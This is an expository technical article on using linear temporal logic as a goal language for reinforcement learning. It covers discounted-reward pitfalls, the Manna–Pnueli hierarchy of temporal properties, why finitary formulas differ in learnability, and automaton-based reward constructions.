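# Linear temporal logic as a goal language for reinforcement learning, and why finitary and non-finitary goals differ in what can be learned

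## Learning agents, and goals written as temporal formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. It can express that something eventually happens, that something never happens, or that one condition holds until another becomes true. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a tool for reasoning about computer programs, and since the 2010s researchers have also used it to set goals for learning agents, because a goal such as "reach the flag and never step on water" translates almost directly into LTL. This goal concerns an endless future, but a learner only ever has finite experience. Some formulas are finitary, which means that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether they hold. The others are non-finitary, and the guarantees a learner can offer for them are very different from those for finitary formulas.

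### Environments, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment whose workings it does not know, observes what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to score better on a measure a designer has chosen.

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, P, s₀). S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, s₀ is the agent's starting state, and P gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent knows S and A but not P, which causes nearly all the difficulties discussed below.

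A policy is a rule for picking actions. A general policy takes the history of states and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action, while a Markovian policy uses only the current state. Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, which is an infinite sequence of states w[0], w[1], w[2] and so on. Both the environment and the policy can be random, so together they determine a probability distribution over trajectories.

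An objective κ gives each trajectory a number, higher for better. The value of a policy π is the average of that number over the trajectories that π produces:

V(π) = E[κ(w)]

The optimal value V* is the highest value any policy achieves (strictly, the supremum), and a policy is ε-optimal if its value is at least V* − ε.

Most work in reinforcement learning uses one family of objectives. The designer chooses a reward function R, which attaches a number to each state, and a discount factor γ of at least 0 and less than 1. The score of a trajectory is then the discounted sum

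κ(w) = R(w[0]) + γ·R(w[1]) + γ²·R(w[2]) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now, and one a hundred steps away counts for less than 0.003 per cent. This discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. It also helps the learner, because what a policy does in the distant future hardly affects its score.

### A robot, a flag and some water

In the MIT doctoral thesis *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, Yang (2025) describes a robot that starts in the upper left corner of a small grid. Some tiles are water and one holds a flag. At every step the robot stays still or tries to move to a neighbouring tile, and each attempted move has a 0.1 probability of slipping in one of the four compass directions. The designer wants the robot to reach the flag without stepping on water. The obvious encoding gives a positive reward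 at the flag and a penalty for every step on water, and discounts both.

Yang held the reward for reaching the flag fixed, varied the penalty for stepping on water, and computed the exact probability that the robot does what the designer wanted. This probability is close to zero when the penalty is too mild, because the robot takes the shorter route through the water. It is also close to zero when the penalty is too harsh, because the robot never leaves its starting tile, where it is sure to stay dry. The probability is highest when the reward for a step on water is between about −4 and −0.5.

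That range shifts when the discount factor γ moves from 0.8 to 0.9, probably because discounting shrinks the reward for a distant flag more than the penalties along the way, which come sooner. A flag ten moves away keeps 35 per cent of its value at γ = 0.9 but only 11 per cent at γ = 0.8, so a trip that is worth the risk at 0.9 may not be worth it at 0.8.

These numbers come from exact calculation with known slip probabilities, so better training would not change them. Even a perfect learner will learn the wrong behaviour if the penalty is wrong. The right penalty depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer of a learning agent does not know.

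The good range in this grid is probably wide enough for a few trial runs to find. But *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a smaller example in which tuning the penalty cannot help. The agent has two options. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal by a clean path with probability 1 − p, and otherwise drops the agent into a bad state that it can never leave. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal without touching a bad state. The first option never does this and the second does it with probability 1 − p, so the second is better for every p below 1.

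Now take γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, and a penalty r for each step in a bad state. The first option is worth 0.64 − 0.8r. The second is worth 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr, where the factor 4 is the discounted length of an eternity in the bad state. The second option therefore scores higher only if

r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works, and raising it makes the problem worse. Only values below −0.48 produce the intended choice, which means rewarding the agent for reaching bad states.

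Discounted reward fails here because it adds up visits to bad states, while the designer cares only whether there are any. Littman and colleagues point out that penalizing only the first visit would solve the problem. But that penalty depends on whether a bad state has already been visited, and a reward function defined on the states of this MDP can't keep track of that.

Sometimes the mistake in the reward is cruder. Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, describe a boat-race environment in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designer wanted the agent to complete laps of the course, but it learns to go back and forth over a single tile.

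### Stating the goal itself

Shao (2025) observes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that designers' wishes are often qualitative. Turning them into numbers causes much of the trouble. LTL lets the designer skip that step, at least when stating the goal.

A formula is built from atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false in each state. The gridworld needs two, goal and water. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that hold there, and so turns a sequence of tiles into a sequence of labels. Because the formula refers only to labels, it can be used for a grid of any size or shape. The labels must be correct, because if L leaves a puddle unmarked, the robot can walk through it and still satisfy a formula that forbids water.

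The grammar is short. With a standing for any atomic proposition, a formula φ takes one of these forms:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | F φ | G φ | φ U φ

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and the four letters are the temporal operators. To define these operators, let w be an infinite sequence of labels and let w[i:] be the part of w from step i onwards.

- a is true of w if a is among the labels at w[0].
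- X φ ("next") is true of w if φ is true of w[1:].
- F φ ("eventually") is true of w if φ is true of w[i:] for some i ≥ 0.
- G φ ("always") is true of w if φ is true of w[i:] for every i ≥ 0.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true of w if there is some j ≥ 0 such that ψ is true of w[j:], and φ is true of w[k:] for every k from 0 up to but not including j.

In these definitions, the future includes the present, so F goal is already true for a robot that starts on the flag. Unlike the English word "until", φ U ψ requires ψ to come true at some point, so a robot that stays dry forever but never reaches the flag does not satisfy ¬water U goal. F φ is an abbreviation for true U φ, and G φ is an abbreviation for ¬F ¬φ.

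Most of the logic's expressive power comes from nesting operators. Alechina and Logan give the example G((¬passport ∨ ¬ticket) → X ¬board_flight), where the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that at every moment, if a traveller lacks a passport or a ticket, they do not board a flight at the next moment.

Yang writes the robot's goal as F goal ∧ G ¬water. The English sentence can also be read as ¬water U goal, the form Littman and colleagues use for the task of avoiding bad states on the way to a goal. Every trajectory that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, but the converse is false. Suppose a robot crosses two dry tiles, reaches the flag, steps into water on the next move, and then stays on dry land forever. Its trajectory satisfies ¬water U goal because the robot was dry until it reached the flag. It violates F goal ∧ G ¬water because G ¬water still applies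 afterward.

Whether the difference matters depends on the environment. In Yang's grid only attempted moves slip, so a robot that has reached the flag dry can stop there and remain dry. The best achievable probability is therefore the same for both formulas, although a policy that enters the water after reaching the flag can be optimal for the "until" formula and have value zero for the "always" formula. If every action on every tile instead carried at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in water, the robot would eventually get wet with probability 1. The "always" formula would then have value zero under every policy, so a learner maximising it would have no reason to prefer one route to another, whereas the "until" formula would still give better routes higher values.

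### From a formula to a value

A formula φ is either true or false of a trajectory, so it fits the earlier scheme as an objective with κ(w) = 1 if the labelled trajectory satisfies φ and κ(w) = 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is the average of this objective, which is the probability that the policy's trajectory satisfies φ. An LTL learner tries to maximize this satisfaction probability.

The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which maximizing the probability of satisfying a formula and maximizing discounted reward favor different actions. From the start, the first action leads to the target with probability one half and otherwise to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the target with some small probability q at each step. The second action is best for the formula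 F target because the agent eventually reaches the target with probability 1, though it may wait a long time. Under a reward of 1 for each step spent at the target, the first action is worth γ/(2(1 − γ)) and the second qγ²/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γq)). With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.05, these values are 4.5 and about 2.8, so an agent maximizing discounted reward chooses the first action.

The discounted learner may not be wrong. Someone who needs to reach the target soon might prefer the coin flip, but satisfaction probability does not depend on speed. Nor does it depend on the degree of failure, so a robot that clips one puddle on its way to the flag scores the same as one that spends all day in puddles. An LTL objective is the right choice when the designer's goal is all-or-nothing.

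Good policies for formulas may also need memory. For example, an agent may have to go to a place t and then return to s. In a corridor between the two, the correct action depends on whether the agent has already been to t, but the corridor looks the same both times. A Markovian policy acts the same way in both cases, which is why the definition of a policy let it depend on the whole history.

LTL cannot express some goals, such as Yang's example "reach the flag without stepping on water, then retrace your steps". It can express others only with long formulas. For example, the formula for "reach the flag dry within fifteen steps" grows combinatorially in size with the number of steps.

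### Familiar tasks as formulas

Several standard test problems of reinforcement learning have very short translations. The table has three of them, followed by three other tasks from Yang.

| Task | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | G up | The pole never falls |
| Mountain-Car | F goal | The car gets to the top of the hill at some time |
| Pendulum | F G up | From some step on, the pendulum stays upright for good |
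| Software monitor | G F check | There is always another health check to come |
| Taxi | F(pickup1 ∧ F pickup2) ∧ G fuel | Passenger one, then passenger two, with fuel throughout |
| Assembly arm | X X drop | The arm drops the item exactly two steps from the start |

The order of the operators matters in the third and fourth rows. A pendulum that spins forever, passing through the top on each turn, satisfies G F up but not F G up, because it never stays at the top.

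The formulas and the rewards used in practice each leave something out. In *Cart Pole*, a test problem from the widely used software library Gymnasium, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it, and earns +1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart runs off the track, or, in the current version, after 500 steps. A controller that keeps the pole up for 500 steps but would drop it at step 600 earns the maximum reward, yet it violates G up, which requires the pole to stay up forever. The formula, however, does not mention the track; a closer translation would be G(up ∧ on_track).

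In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the car loses a point per time step until it reaches the flag on the right-hand hill, with a cut-off at 200 steps, so the reward favours the fastest climb. But the formula F goal is true whether the car arrives after a hundred steps or a hundred million. In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, the pendulum starts in a random position and the agent applies torque to swing it upright. The formula F G up has the F in front to allow for an initial period in which the pendulum hangs down, and it puts no limit on how long that period lasts.

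The cut-offs at 200 and 500 steps change the kind of goal, because they set a fixed step by which the result is known. Of the six formulas in the table, only X X drop, which is finitary, has such a deadline.

### What a learner can promise

The learner does not know P, so it has to learn about the environment by sampling. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the set-up as a simulator with two functions. The function reset() returns the environment to a starting state, and step(a) carries out action a, draws the next state according to P and reports it. The simulator may be a computer program or the actual robot. In both cases the learner sees only outcomes and has to estimate the probabilities from them. If it tries an action many times in the same state and reaches a particular next state about half the time, it can estimate the probability of that transition at one half. The error in this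 estimate shrinks with more trials but never quite disappears.

The set-up includes resets because the value of a formula concerns trajectories that begin at s₀, and the learner must be able to return there to try again. Without a reset, a robot that fell into a pit on its first attempt would learn nothing more about how to reach the flag.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, also consider a more permissive setting, called a generative model, in which the learner can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state. They treat ordinary reinforcement learning as a special case of this setting, so anything impossible with a generative model is also impossible with resets.

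However the samples arrive, they can be unlucky. A slippery tile may happen not to slip during the whole of training. No learner can rule this out, so the standard guarantee allows for it. The guarantee goes by the name probably approximately correct, or PAC. The learner receives two tolerances, ε and δ, draws N samples, and outputs a policy π. It meets the guarantee if

Pr(V(π) ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

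where the probability is over the samples. The tolerance ε limits how much worse than the best policy the result may be, and δ limits how often training may go wrong altogether. Suppose the best policy in the gridworld reaches the flag dry with probability 0.9, and the designer asks for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then the training procedure must have at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a policy that succeeds with probability 0.85 or more.

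The number of samples N may depend on 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A| and the objective. It may not depend on the transition probabilities P, so the same bound must hold for every environment of that size. An objective is PAC-learnable if some algorithm meets the guarantee under this condition. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that the condition lets the agent know when to stop. If the necessary N depended on P, a learner could be converging towards the best policy and still be unable to tell how many more samples it needed.

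Definitions differ on how fast N may grow. Yang and colleagues require N to be at most polynomial in the four quantities, so that learning is efficient. Yang's later thesis, in its definition for general objectives, accepts any finite bound. If an objective fails even this looser test, no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every environment.

RMax, a standard algorithm, has a PAC guarantee for discounted rewards. Informally, this is possible because of the fading described earlier. Beyond a certain horizon, nothing the agent does can change its score by more than ε, so the learner needs to understand the environment only up to that horizon. But in the gridworld, the guarantee is only that the policy will be near-optimal for the penalty and discount factor the designer chose, and that policy may be to stand still. The formula F goal ∧ G ¬water expresses what the designer actually wants,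 and it gives later steps no less weight, since stepping into water after a million dry steps makes it just as false as doing so on the first move.

When can a learner that does not know the transition probabilities guarantee a near-optimal policy for a temporal formula after finitely many steps? No learner can do this for any non-finitary formula, so what assumptions or requirements must be relaxed to get a useful guarantee for those formulas?

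## Which properties a finite observation can settle (1977–1990)

Temporal logic entered computer science because some programs are not meant to finish. Classical correctness proofs concerned programs that take an input, compute and halt, and such a program is correct if its final output is right. Pnueli observed in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) that halting is abnormal for an operating system, whose users care whether it keeps answering their requests.

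Pnueli modelled a program as a set of states, a starting state, and a relation that lists the possible next states of each state. He then sorted requirements by how many separate moments are needed to state them. An invariance requirement involves one moment, since it requires a condition to hold at every time t. For example, the program never divides by zero, or two processes are never in their critical sections (code that only one process may run at a time) together. An eventuality requirement involves two moments, such as when every request that arrives at a time t₁ must be granted at some time t₂ no earlier than t₁. In LTL, these requirements are formulas such as G ¬divide_by_zero and G(request → F grant).

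Pnueli also mentioned questions of timing, such as whether the response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but left them aside. The theory therefore began without the deadlines that make a formula finitary.

### Bad things and good things

Also in 1977, Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness", which most people still use. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. A specification usually needs both. If it requires only that two processes are never in a critical section at the same time, a program that lets neither in satisfies it, just as a robot that never leaves its starting tile satisfies G ¬water.

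Lamport's descriptions were informal. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave a precise definition of liveness and slightly revised Lamport's later definition of safety. They treat a property as the set of infinite sequences that meet the requirement, and both definitions depend on prefixes, the finite beginnings of a sequence.

- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
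- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has at least one continuation that puts the whole in P.

A bad thing must be irreparable and happen at an identifiable moment, but a good thing can be spread over an entire execution, as in Alpern and Schneider's example of a process that makes progress infinitely often.

They also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every sequence whose prefixes can all be extended into P. The liveness part contains P and every sequence outside the safety part, so the intersection of the two is P. The liveness part is a liveness property because every finite sequence can be extended into it. If a finite sequence can be extended into P, that extension is also in the liveness part. If it can't, all its continuations lie outside the safety part and therefore in the liveness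 part.

For the robot's goal F goal ∧ G ¬water, the safety part is G ¬water, because a robot that is still dry could always reach the flag later. The liveness part is F(goal ∨ water). A trajectory that enters water satisfies the liveness part but violates the safety part, so it does not satisfy the goal.

The safety–liveness split is too coarse to show what a finite observation can settle. F goal and G F check are both liveness properties, but seeing the robot reach the flag confirms F goal, while no number of health checks confirms that there will always be another. The label "liveness" is also not very informative by itself, since Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties when there are at least two states.

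### Six classes and a seventh without a name

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, kept the safety class and divided up the rest. They start from a set Φ of finite sequences, which one can think of as the good prefixes, and build four kinds of property from it. An infinite sequence has the

- safety property if all its prefixes are in Φ,
- guarantee property if at least one prefix is in Φ,
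- recurrence property if infinitely many prefixes are in Φ,
- persistence property if all but finitely many prefixes are in Φ.

If Φ consists of the finite sequences that end in a state where a holds, the safety, guarantee, recurrence and persistence properties built from it are G a, F a, G F a and F G a, respectively. Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the obligation class. Combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the reactivity class, which contains every LTL formula.

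The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa, since "not always a" means "eventually not a". Recurrence and persistence properties are related in the same way. The classes are also nested. For example, the safety property G a is also a recurrence property, because a always holds exactly when infinitely many prefixes consist only of a-states. The obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties.

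The class that matters most for learning, the finitary formulas, lies below all of these. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the formula has the same truth value on any two infinite sequences with the same first H entries. Yang and colleagues list this class as the lowest of seven and credit all seven to a 1987 conference presentation by Manna and Pnueli. The conference proceedings contain only an abstract, and the full text of 1990 has six classes, as does Manna (2009), *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a documentation page for the temporal-formula software Spot, does include the overlap of safety and guarantee, but describes it as unnamed and labels it B.

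The table gives one formula for each class, and the last two columns are about that formula. A prefix confirms the formula if every possible continuation makes it true, and refutes it if every possible continuation makes it false.

| Class | Example | When true, does some prefix confirm it? | When false, does some prefix refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | a ∧ X a | Yes, within two entries | Yes, within two entries |
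| Guarantee | F a | Yes | No |
| Safety | G a | No | Yes |
| Obligation | F a ∧ G b | No | Only if b fails |
| Recurrence | G F a | No | No |
| Persistence | F G a | No | No |
| Reactivity | G F a ∧ F G b | No | No |

The familiar tasks include an example of every class except reactivity. Cart-Pole's G up is a safety property, Mountain-Car's F goal is a guarantee property, the taxi's formula is an obligation property, the software monitor's G F check is a recurrence property, and the pendulum's F G up is a persistence property. Manna and Pnueli illustrate reactivity with strong fairness in a scheduler, which means that if a transition is enabled infinitely often, the system takes it infinitely often.

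English hides these differences. Manna and Pnueli list five things that "the system responds to requests" could mean:

- A request at the very start gets a response at some time (guarantee).
- If there is ever a request, the earliest one gets a response (obligation).
- Every request gets a response (recurrence), which is Pnueli's eventuality of 1977.
- After a request, the system eventually settles into the desired condition and stays there (persistence).
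- Infinitely many requests get infinitely many responses (reactivity), which allows the system to ignore any finite number of them.

Finitary formulas are rare among the specifications people write. The Spot documentation classifies 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. When each pattern is assigned to its most precise class, 37 are safety properties, 12 recurrence, 2 obligation, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee and 1 persistence, and none is finitary. Of 200 random formulas that Spot generated over two propositions, 59 were finitary, probably because many random formulas simplify to something trivial. The 55 patterns are the better guide to what designers want, but they come from software verification, and robot tasks might look different.

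### What an observer can conclude

Suppose someone watches a single trajectory without knowing what produces it, and has to say after each step whether a formula is true. They can justify "true" only if every continuation of what they have seen satisfies the formula, and "false" only if none does. Runtime monitoring, the practice of checking a program while it runs, uses a third verdict, "inconclusive", for all other cases.

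Software can produce these verdicts using monitors. In Spot, a monitor is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the prefixes that can still be extended to a sequence satisfying the formula. As soon as it rejects a prefix, the formula is false. When a second monitor, built for the negation, rejects a prefix, no continuation can make the formula false, so the formula is true. While both accept, the verdict is inconclusive.

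In the earlier example, the robot crosses two dry tiles, reaches the flag and then steps into water. The verdict for ¬water U goal is inconclusive on the first two tiles and becomes true at the flag, and the later step into water doesn't change it. The verdict for F goal ∧ G ¬water is still inconclusive at the flag, since the robot could still get wet, and becomes false one step later.

If the robot stops at the flag and stays there, it satisfies F goal ∧ G ¬water, but no observer can ever confirm this, however many dry steps they have seen. The verdict also stays inconclusive if the robot wanders over dry land forever without finding the flag, although the formula is then false. The first verdict stays open because a finite observation can refute G ¬water but never confirm it, and the second because a finite observation can confirm F goal but never refute it.

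A monitor is useless for G F check, because any finite record of health checks could be followed by checks forever or by none at all. Neither automaton ever rejects, so the verdict never changes. The same holds for F G up, since a pendulum that has been upright for an hour may fall and stay down, and one that has just fallen may recover for good.

An inconclusive verdict means that the labels observed so far neither prove nor refute the property. It does not measure how likely the property is to hold. If a server has passed a check every minute for ten years, an observer has good reason to expect it to pass the next one. But that expectation depends on an assumption about the server, such as that its behaviour is stable, and the sequence of labels alone does not justify that assumption.

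### The robot with fifteen steps

A deadline changes the class of the robot's goal, but only if it covers every part of the formula. Let F≤15 mean "at some time from step 0 to step 15" and G≤15 mean "at every time from step 0 to step 15". Both are shorthand for LTL formulas that repeat the operator X, so they do not extend the logic.

| Formula | In words | Class |
|---|---|---|
| F goal ∧ G ¬water | Reach the flag some time, stay dry forever | Obligation |
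| F≤15 goal ∧ G ¬water | Reach the flag by step 15, stay dry forever | Safety |
| F goal ∧ G≤15 ¬water | Reach the flag some time, stay dry up to step 15 | Guarantee |
| F≤15 goal ∧ G≤15 ¬water | Reach the flag by step 15, stay dry up to then | Finitary |
| ¬water U goal | Stay dry until reaching the flag | Guarantee |
| ¬water U goal, with goal by step 15 | The same, with a deadline | Finitary |

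The second row is the easiest to misclassify. Its formula is a safety property, not a finitary one, even though the robot has only fifteen steps to find the flag. Every failure is visible in finite time, because either step 15 passes without the flag or the robot gets wet, but success also requires the robot to stay dry at every later step. In the third row, the ban on water expires and the search for the flag has no time limit, so an observer can confirm success but may wait forever for a failure.

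Yang's fifteen-step version of the gridworld task is the fourth row. Sixteen entries, w[0] to w[15], always decide it, so H = 16. The deadline matters less with the "until" formula, ¬water U goal, because getting wet before reaching the flag already refutes it. A time limit is needed only for the case where the robot stays dry and never reaches the flag.

### Why finitary means both safety and guarantee

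An LTL formula is finitary exactly when it is both a safety and a guarantee property. Yang and colleagues rely on this equivalence but do not prove it. To show that a finitary formula is both, let φ be finitary with horizon H, and let Φ be the set of all length-H prefixes of sequences that satisfy φ. A sequence satisfies φ exactly when it has a prefix in Φ, so φ is a guarantee property. The negation ¬φ is finitary with the same horizon, so it is also a guarantee property. Since the negation of a guarantee property is a safety property, φ is a safety property as well.

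The converse is harder to prove. If φ is both a guarantee and a safety property, then every sequence has a prefix that confirms φ if it is true of that sequence and refutes it if it is false. But this prefix might be 10 entries long for one sequence and 10 million for another, and it isn't obvious that a single H is enough for all of them.

A finite sequence is undecided if φ is true for some of its continuations and false for others. Every prefix of an undecided sequence is also undecided, because any continuation of the sequence is also a continuation of the prefix. The undecided sequences therefore form a tree, in which the root is the empty sequence and each step away from the root adds one entry. If the empty sequence is already decided, φ is always true or always false, and there is nothing to prove.

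Each entry is a set of atomic propositions. With k propositions there are 2ᵏ possible entries, so each point of the tree has at most 2ᵏ branches. The robot example has two propositions, goal and water, so each point has at most four branches.

If no H works, there are undecided sequences of every length, so the tree is infinite. By König's lemma, an infinite tree in which every point has finitely many branches contains an infinite path. The path starts at the root, which has infinitely many points below it. Because the root has finitely many branches, at least one must lead to infinitely many of those points. The path follows that branch to the next point, where the same argument applies, so it can continue forever.

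The path defines an infinite sequence with no prefix that decides φ. This contradicts the result above that every infinite sequence has such a prefix, so a single H works for all sequences.

In reverse, the argument shows that every non-finitary formula has at least one sequence on which an observer stays undecided forever. Yang and colleagues call such sequences uncommittable words, and the proof that non-finitary formulas cannot be learned in every environment builds on them.

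The overlap of the safety and guarantee classes equals the finitary class only because the number of possible entries is finite. Suppose an entry could contain any whole number, and take the property "if the first entry is n, then a holds at step n". The first n + 1 entries always settle it, so it is both a safety and a guarantee property, but no single H is large enough for every n. Manna and Pnueli allow infinite sets of states, so in their general setting the overlap is larger than the finitary class. For LTL over finitely many propositions, the overlap is exactly the finitary class.

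Manna and Pnueli also describe these classes geometrically. They define the distance between two sequences as 2⁻ʲ, where j is the first position at which they differ, so sequences with a long common beginning are close together. Under this distance, safety properties are the closed sets and guarantee properties are the open sets. For example, the trajectories of robots that reach the flag at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on can converge to the trajectory of a robot that wanders forever and never arrives. Each of these trajectories satisfies F goal but their limit does not, so F goal is not closed. For any finitary formula, there is a fixed distance such that two sequences closer than that always give the formula the same truth value.

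König's lemma shows that H exists but doesn't give its value, which can be computed from an automaton. In Spot's description, a property in the bottom class has a monitor whose only cycles are states that loop to themselves on every input. Once a run reaches such a state, the verdict can no longer change, and every run either reaches one or is rejected on the way. Yang computes H as the longest distance from the start of a similar automaton to one of its final states.

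### Two other meanings of "finitary"

Manna and Pnueli use "finitary" differently, calling any set of finite sequences, such as the set Φ above, a finitary property. An infinitary property is any set of infinite sequences, so even a ∧ X a, read as an LTL formula, is infinitary by their definition.

The more confusing case is finitary fairness, which Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger introduced in the 1990s. An ordinary fairness condition forbids a scheduler from neglecting a waiting process forever. Finitary fairness also requires each execution to have some bound k on how long a process can wait. This bound is not fixed in advance and may differ between executions.

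If the gaps between the software monitor's health checks are 1, 2, 3, 4 steps and so on, it satisfies G F check but fails the corresponding bounded condition, because no k bounds the gaps. If it runs a check every million steps, a bound exists, but someone who has watched for a thousand steps cannot tell, because any gap seen so far is compatible with some larger k. Finite observation can neither confirm nor refute the bounded condition. Fixing k at ten gives a safety property, "a check at least every ten steps", but this would be finitary in the sense that matters for learning only if the whole task also had a limit.

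### Why verification could do without the class

The class at the bottom of the hierarchy could go unnamed for so long because people who verify programs can reason from the program itself instead of watching it run. To prove an invariance, Pnueli shows that the condition holds in the starting state and that every possible transition preserves it. By induction, the condition then holds forever, so a verifier can establish G ¬divide_by_zero for a server before anyone switches it on. To prove an eventuality, a verifier assigns a whole number to each state and shows that the number falls with every step until the desired event happens. Since a whole number cannot keep falling forever, the event must happen. Both methods work for non-finitary formulas but require the full list of transitions.

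Pnueli used König's lemma to show that if each state of a program has finitely many successors and every execution from a given state eventually reaches the desired event, then some number n bounds the wait for all executions from that state. The bound depends on the program, since "eventually" itself sets no limit on the wait.

That argument fails in random environments. In the waiting state described earlier, the agent moves to the target with probability q at each step, so it arrives with probability 1. But in one possible execution it waits forever, which violates the condition that every execution arrives, and no n bounds the wait. The chance that the agent is still waiting after 100 steps is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.6 per cent for q = 0.05 and about 95 per cent for q = 0.0005. Someone who knows q can calculate how many steps bring this chance below any given tolerance, but a learner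 does not know q at the start.

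## From planning in known environments to rewards for learners (1985–2022)

A planner that knows the transition probabilities of an MDP can plan for a goal that concerns infinitely many steps. Moshe Vardi began the study of temporal goals in MDPs in 1985, and Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis published a general method in 1995. The planner turns the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the MDP, finds the regions where the agent can satisfy the formula forever, and maximises the probability of reaching one of them. Since 2014, researchers have tried to use the same construction to define rewards for learners.

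### The product and its end components

The automaton reads the labels of a trajectory one at a time and changes state in response, so its state summarises the past. If the task is to visit a place t and then return to s, one automaton state could mean "t not visited yet" and another "t visited". A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting transitions, and it accepts a sequence of labels if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. It can't accept by stopping in a final state because the sequence never ends. For G F a, a single state with a loop is enough, and the loop is accepting whenever a is among the labels.

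The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. If δ is the automaton's transition function, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is

P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise

A Markovian policy in the product can use q as memory, which is all it needs in the corridor between t and s.

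An end component of an MDP is a set of states, with one or more permitted actions in each, where the permitted actions never lead out of the set and let the agent get from any state in it to any other. An agent in an end component can stay there forever and, with probability 1, visit every state in it infinitely often. Under any policy, the trajectory eventually settles in some end component with probability 1. This is because if the agent takes an action in some state infinitely often, every possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often, so the states and actions that keep recurring have no way out. Whether the formula holds then depends only on which end component the trajectory settles in.

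Here is a small case for G F a, where a means that a robot is at its charger.

- In the hall, the robot can wait, which keeps it there. It can take the ramp, which leads to the workshop with probability 0.8 and into a pit with probability 0.2. Or it can take the ledge, which leads to either with probability 0.5.
- In the workshop, an attempt to dock succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.
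- At the charger, the only action takes the robot back to the workshop.
- No action leads out of the pit.

The automaton has one state, so the product has the same structure as the environment. It has three end components: waiting in the hall, lying in the pit, and moving back and forth between workshop and charger. Only the last contains a state where a holds. The robot can satisfy G F a with probability 1 from the workshop, since it will dock again and again however small q is. Its best option from the hall is to take the ramp, so the value there is 0.8.

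Changing 0.8 to 0.6 changes the value of the hall. Changing q from 0.9 to one in a million changes no values, but at q = 0 the robot never docks and every value falls to zero. The two kinds of probability play these different roles for every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes the method of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis in two steps. The planner first finds the set of product states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, and then computes the best probability of reaching that set. The first step needs only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities, and graph algorithms can do it efficiently.

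A learner has no such list. If a thousand attempts to dock have all failed, q may be zero or just very small. The value of the hall is 0 if q is zero and 0.8 if q is positive.

### Rewards from Rabin pairs

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every formula. Suppose one accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy F G up. After a long enough upright stretch, it would have to take an accepting transition. If the pendulum then fell once and stood up again, the automaton would have to take another accepting transition after a further upright stretch, and so on. It would therefore accept a sequence in which the pendulum falls infinitely often, which violates F G up.

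A deterministic Rabin automaton avoids this problem by using a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) of state sets. It accepts if, for at least one pair, it visits the "bad" set Bᵢ only finitely often and the "good" set Gᵢ infinitely often. For F G up, two states are enough. The automaton is in the good state when the last label included up and in the bad state when it did not. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, though its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Planners for known environments, such as the one in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011), relied on these automata.

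Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, turned the Rabin pairs into rewards. For pair i, the reward in product state (s, q) is

Wᵢ(s, q) = w_G if q is in Gᵢ, w_B if q is in Bᵢ, and 0 otherwise

with w_G > 0 and w_B < 0. The learner maximises the discounted sum once for each pair and then checks which of the resulting policies, if any, satisfies the formula with probability 1. A discount factor near 1 is meant to make the agent return to Gᵢ forever, and a harsh w_B is meant to stop it returning to Bᵢ. The paper's main theorem states that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there are a pair i, a discount factor γ* and a penalty w_B* such that maximising Wᵢ finds such a policy whenever γ ≥ γ* and w_B ≤ w_B*.

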